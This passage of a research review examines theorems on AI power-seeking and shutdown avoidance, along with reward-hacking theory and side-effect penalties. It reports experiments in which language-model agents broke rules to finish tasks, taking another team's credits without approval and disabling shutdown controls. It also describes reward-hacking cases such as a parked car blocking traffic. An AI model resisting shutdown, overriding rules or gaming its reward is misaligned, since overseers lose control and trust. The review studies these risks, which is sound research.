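| original rewards | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | shut down |
| swap with kitchen | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | carry on |
| swap with hall | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | carry on |
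| swap with garden | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | carry on |

Repeating a swap undoes it, so a swap never turns two different assignments into the same one. The swap with the kitchen alone therefore pairs each assignment that favours shutdown with its own assignment that favours carrying on. This means the assignments that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour carrying on.

Turner and colleagues generalise this argument from single end states to sets of options. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach those options only through these two actions. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second. This holds at every discount rate, but it requires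 exact symmetry along the whole path, which few environments have.

A version of the theorems for average reward is easier to apply because it compares only the states where the agent can end up. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, and most environments have many other states where it could end up. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

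The 2021 theorem guarantees only a majority, not the three quarters in the robot example. The claim that optimal policies seek power is also not true by definition, and it fails in one counterexample. There, going north leads to a junction with access to three end states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them. North has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but north-east is optimal two thirds of the time because the best end state is usually one of the two it reaches sooner.

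### What the count assumes

The theorem applies to finite MDPs in which the agent observes the full state. In most real tasks, the agent observes only part of the state, and irregular randomness can break the symmetry the theorem requires.

It also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is a demanding standard. Turner and colleagues point out that, for any person, some policy would choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They sketch a weaker definition of power based on the policies an agent knows how to find, but their main theorems don't use it.

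The word "most" depends on counting every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. An engineer who wants the robot to accept shutdown will give shutdown the 10 on purpose, and then we can't infer anything about that robot from the figure of one quarter. They answer that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

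Counting permutations also treats states as interchangeable labels, much as a table does, but a neural network may learn one assignment much more easily than another.

The theorem alone therefore gives no probability that a particular trained network will resist shutdown. Deriving one would require arguing that the network acts nearly optimally for some reward function, and that training was about as likely to produce one permutation of that function as another. Even then, the conclusion would only be about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

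### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. The rule is retargetable from shutdown to the rooms if some permutation of the parameter always turns a preference for shutdown into a preference for the rooms. If there are n such permutations and their results never coincide, then for every parameter setting that favours shutdown, at least n settings favour the rooms. The robot has three such permutations, which gives the ratio of 3 to 1 found by counting. This settles the question in the 2021 paper of whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency.

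Many rules qualify. The robot could choose the end state with the highest reward, or ignore the rewards and choose at random. It could also choose the end state with the lowest reward, since shutdown has the lowest reward in only one quarter of the assignments. A rule that always chooses shutdown does not qualify, because changing its parameter never changes its choice.

The theorem applies broadly, which also shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. A robot that picks its end state at random avoids shutdown three times out of four because there are more rooms than shutdown states.

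The theorem's predictions depend on what the parameter can redirect. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five possible actions at the start. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. Under most parameter settings, a rule that is retargetable over single actions will choose one of the other four, and the player will die. A rule that is retargetable over final outcomes will usually climb down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive. The theorem applies to both rules, so anyone who uses it to predict what a real system will do has to know which kind of retargetability the system has.

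Turner and Tadepalli treat the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps as the outcome. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that picks the screen with the highest reward leaves the room under most reward functions.

Real learning algorithms can't consider every possible screen. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward based on the items collected, so changing that reward can't send it elsewhere. An agent that explores better might find a key in the first room and a sword in a later room. If it learns to stay for the key, the key must earn more reward than the sword, and swapping their values will make the agent leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be even more retargetable.

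Turner and Tadepalli infer from such cases that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method has to be able to teach many different tasks. This would explain why weak agents don't resist shutdown, as they can't learn the necessary sequence of actions. But the case study is an argument about a game, not a training experiment. Turner and Tadepalli also label its extension to advanced agents as speculation, and this extension assumes that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals.

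The extension therefore replaces the assumption that the agent acts optimally with an assumption that the process that produced it is retargetable in the required sense. This is more plausible for real systems, since nobody expects a large network to be optimal, but it is hard to check because researchers would have to know what the training method would have produced under rewards that nobody used. The extension also still counts all permutations equally.

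### Goals that training leaves open

Training an agent on a chosen reward function rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether avoiding shutdown is still typical among the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When tested with the coin elsewhere, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

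They then put the trained agent in a state that it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Suppose that the learned goal gives a reward of 30 for shutdown and 2 per step for staying in a nearby room. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth 2 × 10 = 20, so shutdown is better. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 300 and shutdown only 2.

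Because both states are new, the swap doesn't affect whether the goal fits the training data. If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. The fraction is three quarters for three such states and 99% for 99. "Often enough" depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if it can be reached within 22 steps, whereas at 0.5 it has to be one step away.

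This result considers only reward functions in the compatible set, and it doesn't assume that the agent pursues the reward used in training. But Krakovna and Kramar do assume that the agent learns a goal that a reward function can represent, that it acts optimally for this goal, and that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training, which is an extreme case.

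The random choice is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because it implies that training has no effect on how the agent treats new states. That is true of a table, but a network generalises from the states it was trained on. Turner made this objection using a network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Under most goals that fit the training data but are arbitrary everywhere else, it would have done neither, so the assumption predicts this network's behaviour poorly.

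Krakovna replied that the goal set can predict that an agent will tend to keep itself running without predicting where it will go, because staying on helps with most of the goals in the set. Krakovna also said that the result was about standard reinforcement learning, not language models. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but still thought the assumptions were unlikely to hold. The maze experiment supports Turner's view of how networks generalise, but it doesn't settle whether they avoid shutdown, because the network had no shutdown action.

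### Turner's reassessment

Turner had doubts about the framework well before this exchange. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a transformative AI system.

When presenting the 2022 paper to readers, Turner went further and described the optimal-policy setting as misleading for work on alignment. Turner's main complaint was that the 2021 paper treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. In deep reinforcement learning, reward determines how training changes the network's parameters, and the resulting network may pursue something else or have no single objective. Turner thought this problem was less severe in the 2022 paper, which, unlike the 2021 paper, might apply to realistic agents and training processes. Turner therefore preferred the 2022 paper for explaining power-seeking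 to other machine learning researchers, but remained proud of the earlier paper within its scope.

It is reasonable to prefer the 2022 theorem, since it can apply to a trained network that isn't optimal. But someone still has to show that the network's training was retargetable over outcomes, and the theorem still counts permutations equally.

Turner still worried that trained agents might seek power, and later proposed a different reason. Many useful tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or access, so training on them repeatedly reinforces behaviour that gains power. An agent might then keep seeking power for its own sake. This argument is based on what training reinforces rather than on counting reward functions, and researchers could investigate it in real networks.

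### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but denies that they support the argument that AI will take power from humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on three challenges. It shares long passages with Thorstad's 2024 working paper, so it is evidently a later version of it.

Thorstad begins by arguing that the larger argument requires agents that are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals is not enough. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

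The theorems show only that many goals favour avoiding shutdown or keeping options open, and an agent could do both for a harmless goal such as saving the whales. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The best reply is that the theorems were meant to supply only one step in the larger argument. Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and resistance to shutdown would matter even in an agent with modest aims. Someone who gives this reply can defend the theorems but has to accept Thorstad's point about the larger argument.

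Another objection is that a designer could easily reverse the result by adding harmless states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The same happens in the robot example if the owner gives the robot nine distinguishable ways to be off. Shutdown then accounts for nine of the 12 end states and is best in three quarters of the assignments.

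Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them harmless. If agents would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

The 2022 framework partly answers this objection, because it can restrict which reward functions count. In part of the *Montezuma's Revenge* analysis, the reward depends only on the items the player holds, so screens that show the same items get the same reward. If all the states in Dreamland must also share one reward, they count as a single option, and shutdown is again best only a quarter of the time. A more practical reply is that an agent that prefers Dreamland does no work, so its developers would probably retrain it until it preferred something else. But both replies add assumptions about what agents care about or how people train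 them, and their conclusions depend largely on those assumptions. The objection therefore defeats any attempt to derive a probability of shutdown resistance from the structure of the environment alone.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of them would make it act differently. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but it doesn't show that this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

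Krakovna and Kramar give the best formal answer, because they permute only the values that training left undetermined. If nothing in training bears on how an agent values some new state, it is fair to ask what other values it could have had. But this again assumes that training leaves those values completely open. People who have never had the chance to rob anyone usually still have a settled view of robbery, because they generalise from other things they have learned. Whether networks generalise as reassuringly is an empirical question, and experiments with CoinRun show that they sometimes don't.

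The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model agents that are supposed to be highly intelligent, ignore designers' efforts, and leave out moral understanding. The objection about simple models is the weakest, because a theorem about optimal policies applies however the agent arrives at its policy. The other two are stronger, and Thorstad develops the one about moral understanding using language models. When asked whether it would give people tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that such a model can recognise an instruction nobody meant literally, but much weaker evidence about what a model will do as an agent when following a rule would keep it from finishing a task.

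### Rule-breaking shortcuts in language-model agents

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured what language-model agents do in that situation. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks to complete on the command line. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, it could disable the controls that were about to stop a training run or shut down its machine.

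The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate was 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these two models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Developers have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

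The comparisons between versions are more informative than the overall rate:

| Change to the task | Effect on shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| official route blocked | +15.7 |
| shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| rules left vague | +4.8 |
| success described as critical | 0.0 |
| permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Agents took a permitted shortcut less often when it was made useless, which suggests that they took shortcuts partly because doing so helped with the task. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

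Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the run records and confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had first opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. Access to a rule is therefore not enough to make an agent follow it, which makes GPT-4o's refusal less reassuring. But the stakes were low, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

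These results don't test the theorems, which hold the environment fixed and count over many possible goals. The benchmark instead assigns each model a task and varies the circumstances. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm instrumental convergence, since a shortcut that helps with one task need not help with a wide range of final goals. The low rate doesn't count against the theorems either, because developers don't pick their training rewards at random from a list of permutations.

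Researchers could test this directly by training many networks in one environment under permuted rewards and counting how many avoid shutdown. The robot example needs only 24 reward assignments, so the test would take little compute with small networks. If training always found the optimal policy, the networks would choose shutdown under exactly six assignments. A different number would show how far the training method itself favours some end states over others, which the equal count leaves out.

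## What have theorems about reward hacking contributed?

Reward hacking happens when an agent raises the reward that people measure (the proxy) while lowering the reward they intended (the true reward). In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of following the track. While the power-seeking theorems fix an environment and vary a single reward function, theorems about reward hacking compare two reward functions in the same environment. They give conditions under which a change of policy that increases one reward decreases the other.

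### Return as a dot product

Work on reward hacking extends Turner and colleagues' discounted visit counts to the occupancy measure, which has an entry for each combination of state and action. In the two-state example from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in state 1, two of the policies have these occupancy measures:

| | reward | always a | always b in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
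| state 1, action a | 1 | 4/3 | 0 |
| state 1, action b | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| state 2, action a | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| state 2, action b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives 2 for the first policy and 1.8 for the second, the same totals as before. A policy's expected return is always this dot product:

J(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a)

Here μ_π is the occupancy measure and R is the reward function written as a list. Some papers multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1, which changes nothing important.

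The identity separates the environment from the reward function. The environment determines which occupancy measures are possible, and these form a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function only picks out a direction through the polytope, so questions about two reward functions become questions about the angle between two directions.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

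*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and unhackable otherwise. A pair is unhackable if one function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if both functions rank all policies identically. The paper investigates whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

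Consider a single state with three actions:

| | true reward | proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| first action | 1 | 1 |
| second action | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| third action | 0 | 0 |
| first action 55% of the time, third 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but the pair of reward functions is still hackable. An agent that moves from the 55/45 mix to the second action raises its proxy reward from 0.55 to 0.60 and lowers its true reward from 0.55 to 0.50.

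The possible policies here form a triangle with one action at each corner. Policies with the same true reward lie on a straight line. The line through the second action also passes through the 50/50 mix of the other two. For the proxy reward, the line through the second action passes through the 60/40 mix instead. Every mix between these two has a higher true reward than the second action but a lower proxy reward. Such mixes exist unless the two lines coincide.

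Skalse and colleagues proved that in any finite MDP where all stochastic policies are available, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't change the result, which holds for any set of policies with nonzero volume, however small.

With a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, other unhackable pairs always exist. The proxy in the example is unhackable if the agent has to commit to one of the three actions. Even then, it is easy to choose a hackable proxy. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

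Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and that developers should check the resulting policies before using them. They also doubted that a reward for a narrow task could be safe without accounting for people's broader values. But they called their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the two disagree only about behaviour that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy reward is hackable just because the robot could in theory solve climate change and earn no proxy reward for it.

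### How far apart are two reward functions?

Hackability is defined as a yes-or-no property, and the answer is nearly always yes. It is more useful to know how much true reward an agent could lose. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions to measure this.

A STARC distance compares two reward functions by how they rank policies. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't measure this, because multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its values but not its ranking of policies, and two functions with tiny values can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. The method first removes any differences that can't affect the ranking, such as a bonus for entering a state that is cancelled, after discounting, by a penalty for leaving it. It then rescales both functions to a standard size and measures the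 distance between them. The result is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy with at least as much proxy reward. This loss, or regret, is measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst possible true returns. It is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two reward functions. For any two reward functions, some such switch loses at least another constant times that distance. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

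In the three-action example, the relevant measure is the angle between the two reward vectors after subtracting each one's average, which is about 6.6 degrees. The proxy is hackable, but the most an agent can lose by following it is 0.1, a tenth of the range of true rewards. This loss occurs when the agent moves from the 60/40 mix to the second action.

These distances also predict regret reasonably well in practice, at least in small problems. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for two earlier measures.

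They also tried a simulated robot arm with continuous states, which the proofs don't cover, and had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the original reward with four others, and the estimates ranked these as expected. But the estimated distance to an equivalent reward function was about 0.9, though the true distance is zero. The ranking was still useful, but a regret bound computed from such an estimate would mean little.

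### Why the true reward rises and then falls

When people train an agent on an imperfect proxy, the true reward often improves at first and then gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the polytope to explain this pattern.

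We can picture training as a path through the polytope that always climbs the proxy reward as steeply as possible. Inside the polytope, the path goes straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and must turn to run along it. The new direction still increases the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

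The triangle shows both possibilities. Training starts with all three actions equally likely, which gives a true reward of 0.5. With the proxy from the table, the path reaches the edge between the first and second actions at a true reward of 0.81, then turns towards the first action and ends at 1. The true reward never falls, although the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives the second action 1.2 instead of 0.6, the path reaches the same edge at a true reward of 0.73, then turns towards the second action and ends at 0.5, so the further training reverses the whole gain.

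Karwowski and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid the fall by stopping early, if the angle between the two reward functions has a known upper limit. Their rule is based on the slope, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance along the path. The slope drops at each turn, and training stops once it is too small to rule out a loss. In the example with 1.2, the angle is about 39 degrees and training stops if the slope falls below 0.57. The slope is 0.91 before the turn and 0.14 after it, so training stops at the turn and the agent keeps the 0.73. With the original proxy, training runs to the end.

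The experiments used small gridworlds, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The stopping rule has to allow for every true reward within the given angle, so it often stops when continuing would have helped.

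The guarantee is hard to use on a large system because it requires the occupancy measure, which is difficult to estimate, and a limit on the angle between the proxy reward and a true reward that nobody has written down. If the limit is too low, the agent may lose as much as it would have without the rule.

The same rise and fall in true reward appears in larger systems. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao and co-workers, who found it when they trained language models against a learned reward. It was less marked with larger reward models and more data. Those results came before the geometric account, so they were not predicted from it. The geometry could explain them, but nobody has checked whether the language models' true reward fell because their policies had reached a boundary.

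### Low error does not mean low regret

Developers often learn a reward function from human judgements and then check its accuracy on held-out examples. The STARC paper warns that this check covers only the kind of behaviour in the examples, even though training an agent on the learned reward changes the agent's behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Skalse and others, 2024) reports that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

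For example, suppose the three actions still have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and make up 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% of the data respectively. A learned reward that is exactly right about the first two actions but assigns 2 to the third has a mean squared error of only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 on the data. But an agent that maximises this learned reward always takes the third action, whose true reward of 0 is the worst possible.

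The average error is small because the data hardly ever contain the third action, but the regret is large because the trained agent takes only that action. Collecting more data of the same kind may eventually correct this mistake, but the mistake can't be detected from the average error.

### Proxies that are good in familiar situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for behaviour they have seen or imagined. Its definition of reward hacking therefore starts with a base policy, an existing way of behaving that the designer could fall back on. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on this proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

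This is less strict than the 2022 definition. The two reward functions may differ greatly on things the base policy never does, and a difference counts as hacking only if training makes the agent perform worse than before.

They then proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is the ratio of new to base occupancy for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

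The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. After rescaling, the remainder has variance 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A standard inequality then limits how much the remainder can add to the apparent gain when the agent's policy is a given χ² divergence from the base policy, so any gain above that limit must come from an increase in true reward.

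The practical recommendation is to train on the proxy reward minus a penalty of λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. In the example with the misjudged third action, r is about 0.97 despite the serious error, and λ is about 0.063. Always taking the third action raises the proxy by 1.25 but incurs a penalty of 1.99. The best policy under the penalised objective takes the first action about 98% of the time and the third about 2%. Its true reward is 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the base policy.

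Developers of language models already penalise a model for moving away from its reference policy, but they usually penalise the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio and so punishes very unusual behaviour less severely. In this example, a KL penalty of any strength would achieve a true reward of at most 0.88.

The usual penalty also compares the probabilities of actions in each state, not how often the agent reaches each state. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of this kind can give a similar guarantee in general. Their counterexample has a good state that the base policy leaves with a small probability at each step. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent raises this probability from 1% to 2%, its action probabilities hardly change, but the discounted time it spends in the good state falls by about a third.

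The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed MDPs where a better policy exists but the lower bound on improvement never rises above zero, so the penalised agent has no provably safe way to improve. The theorem also excludes any policy that does something the base policy never does.

### Testing the recommendation on neural networks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments, training the agents with a standard policy-gradient method. They couldn't compute the occupancy measure of a neural network policy, so they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

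In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward was short commutes. An agent trained only on the proxy parked a car on a motorway slip road. Traffic on the motorway stayed fast, but everyone behind the parked car waited indefinitely. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political consequences of some decisions. A gridworld from Leike and colleagues rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes looked watered from there.

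The fifth environment was language-model training. A model with 1.4 billion parameters learned from a proxy reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five runs:

| | base policy | proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
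| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, while training with the recommended penalty produced a better one. The penalty achieved 86% of the improvement gained by training directly on the true reward in glucose control, but only 16% in the pandemic simulator.

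The evidence is clearest for penalizing occupancy instead of actions. In glucose control, KL and χ² penalties beat the base policy when applied to occupancy (−48.9 and −47.6, respectively) but not when applied to actions. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. Using χ² made a large difference in the tomato gridworld, where no KL penalty on occupancy scored above 7.62, but the best result in the pandemic simulator, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on occupancy.

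The language-model experiment didn't test the switch to occupancy. The model saw one prompt and gave one answer, so its actions couldn't affect which prompts it would see next. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing occupancy is then identical to penalizing action distributions, so the last row of the table compares only χ² with KL. The medians differ little, but χ² was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the trained models won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five χ² runs. With the KL penalty, the win rate ranged from 12% to 54%, because one run had hacked the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, but they didn't train any.

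Several features of the design favour the penalties. The researchers chose environments where reward hacking was likely, and adjusted the training settings to make sure it occurred without a penalty. They also reported each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The formula for λ is meant to solve this problem, but it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. In all four environments other than language-model training, the best χ² penalty had a λ of about 0.2 times σ_P. The formula gives this value when r is about 0.98. With a less accurate proxy, the formula would give a stronger penalty than the one that worked best.

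The experiments are still a fairly good test of transfer. The theory implied that developers should do something they weren't doing, gave a reason for it, and was correct for neural networks in four quite different tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also builds on the definition, starting from the same formula for λ.

### What survives a change of learner

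The guarantee for Q-learning failed to carry over to deep agents because its proof depends on how a table learns, but the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes no assumptions about learning. Two policies that a proxy ranks wrongly are enough to show that it is hackable, whether a table or a network produces them. A language model that chooses among three answers to a prompt can easily represent both the 55/45 mix and the second answer, so the three-action example applies to it unchanged.

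The general theorem assumes that the available policies fill some volume in the space of all policies. A network with fewer parameters than there are combinations of state and action covers only a thin slice of that space, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. Such a network might avoid reward hacking because it can't represent any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, but nobody has a reason to expect that of a large network.

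The definitions also carry over, because hackability, regret and correlation with the true reward don't refer to any method of learning. Some guarantees do too. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower limit holds for any policy that does only what the base policy sometimes does, including one represented by a neural network, because it compares two policies regardless of how training got from one to the other. But a developer can't calculate the limit for a large network, because r and χ² can only be estimated. Impossibility results avoid this problem because they can be used without measuring anything.

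The same generality makes the impossibility theorem a poor guide to what will go wrong. It covers every pair of policies, but training passes through only a few of them. In the three-action example, steepest ascent never makes the bad switch from the 55/45 mix to the second action. True reward did not fall in about 80% of the runs in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Pan and co-workers, in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. These results show that training on a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, but the figures depend on how the researchers chose their proxies, so they don't estimate how often real training goes wrong.

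One response is to consider only the policies that matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the 2022 definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired proxy. With only one comparison to get right, a useful proxy can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues suggested a more ambitious alternative, weighting each wrong ranking by the probability that training would encounter it. The theory would then have to account for the learning algorithm, and it is difficult to predict how a neural network learns.

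## Which safety methods moved from gridworlds to larger models?

Researchers also use small decision problems to design training methods, which they can try on a larger learner without a full theory of how it learns. Attainable utility preservation, one-step approval and training for neutrality about shutdown all began in gridworlds, and researchers have since tried each on neural networks.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

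An engineer can reward a robot for fetching a box but can't list everything it should avoid breaking on the way. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) does without the list. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

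Here Qᵢ is the optimal Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut would break a vase, and one of the random auxiliary rewards is easier to earn while the vase is whole. If breaking the vase lowers that reward's Q-value from 10 to 4, the robot's penalty for taking the shortcut is 6λ. An increase in Q-value brings the same penalty as an equal decrease, so the penalty also discourages the robot from gaining power in roughly the sense of Turner's later theorems.

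Comparing an action with doing nothing can understate the action's impact when its effects are delayed. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an example in which the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that the agent stays on. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at the first step gives an auxiliary value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing gives γ/(1 − γ), which is almost as much, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown itself would give 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. One remedy is to simulate several steps ahead after each choice and compare the results, but this requires a model of the environment, which is easy to supply for a small board and much harder for most real tasks.

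In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP with neural networks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent earns reward for tasks such as creating or removing certain patterns, and may destroy others in the process. AUP agents needed only one randomly generated auxiliary reward to complete their tasks while avoiding many side effects, and the method added modest overhead.

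Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 power-seeking paper with Turner, objected that the formal version of AUP targets optimal agents and differs from the concept behind it. For example, an agent that disables its off switch has intuitively gained a lot of power, but under the formula, its power barely changes, because an optimal agent that did nothing now would disable the switch a step later.

The idea behind the penalty moved to SafeLife, along with the prediction that protecting a few arbitrary abilities also protects things the designer never listed, but no safety theorem moved with them. The SafeLife experiments tested that prediction on damage to patterns, so they provide little evidence about whether the penalty would stop a capable agent from gaining power or resisting shutdown.

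### From tampering to one-step approval

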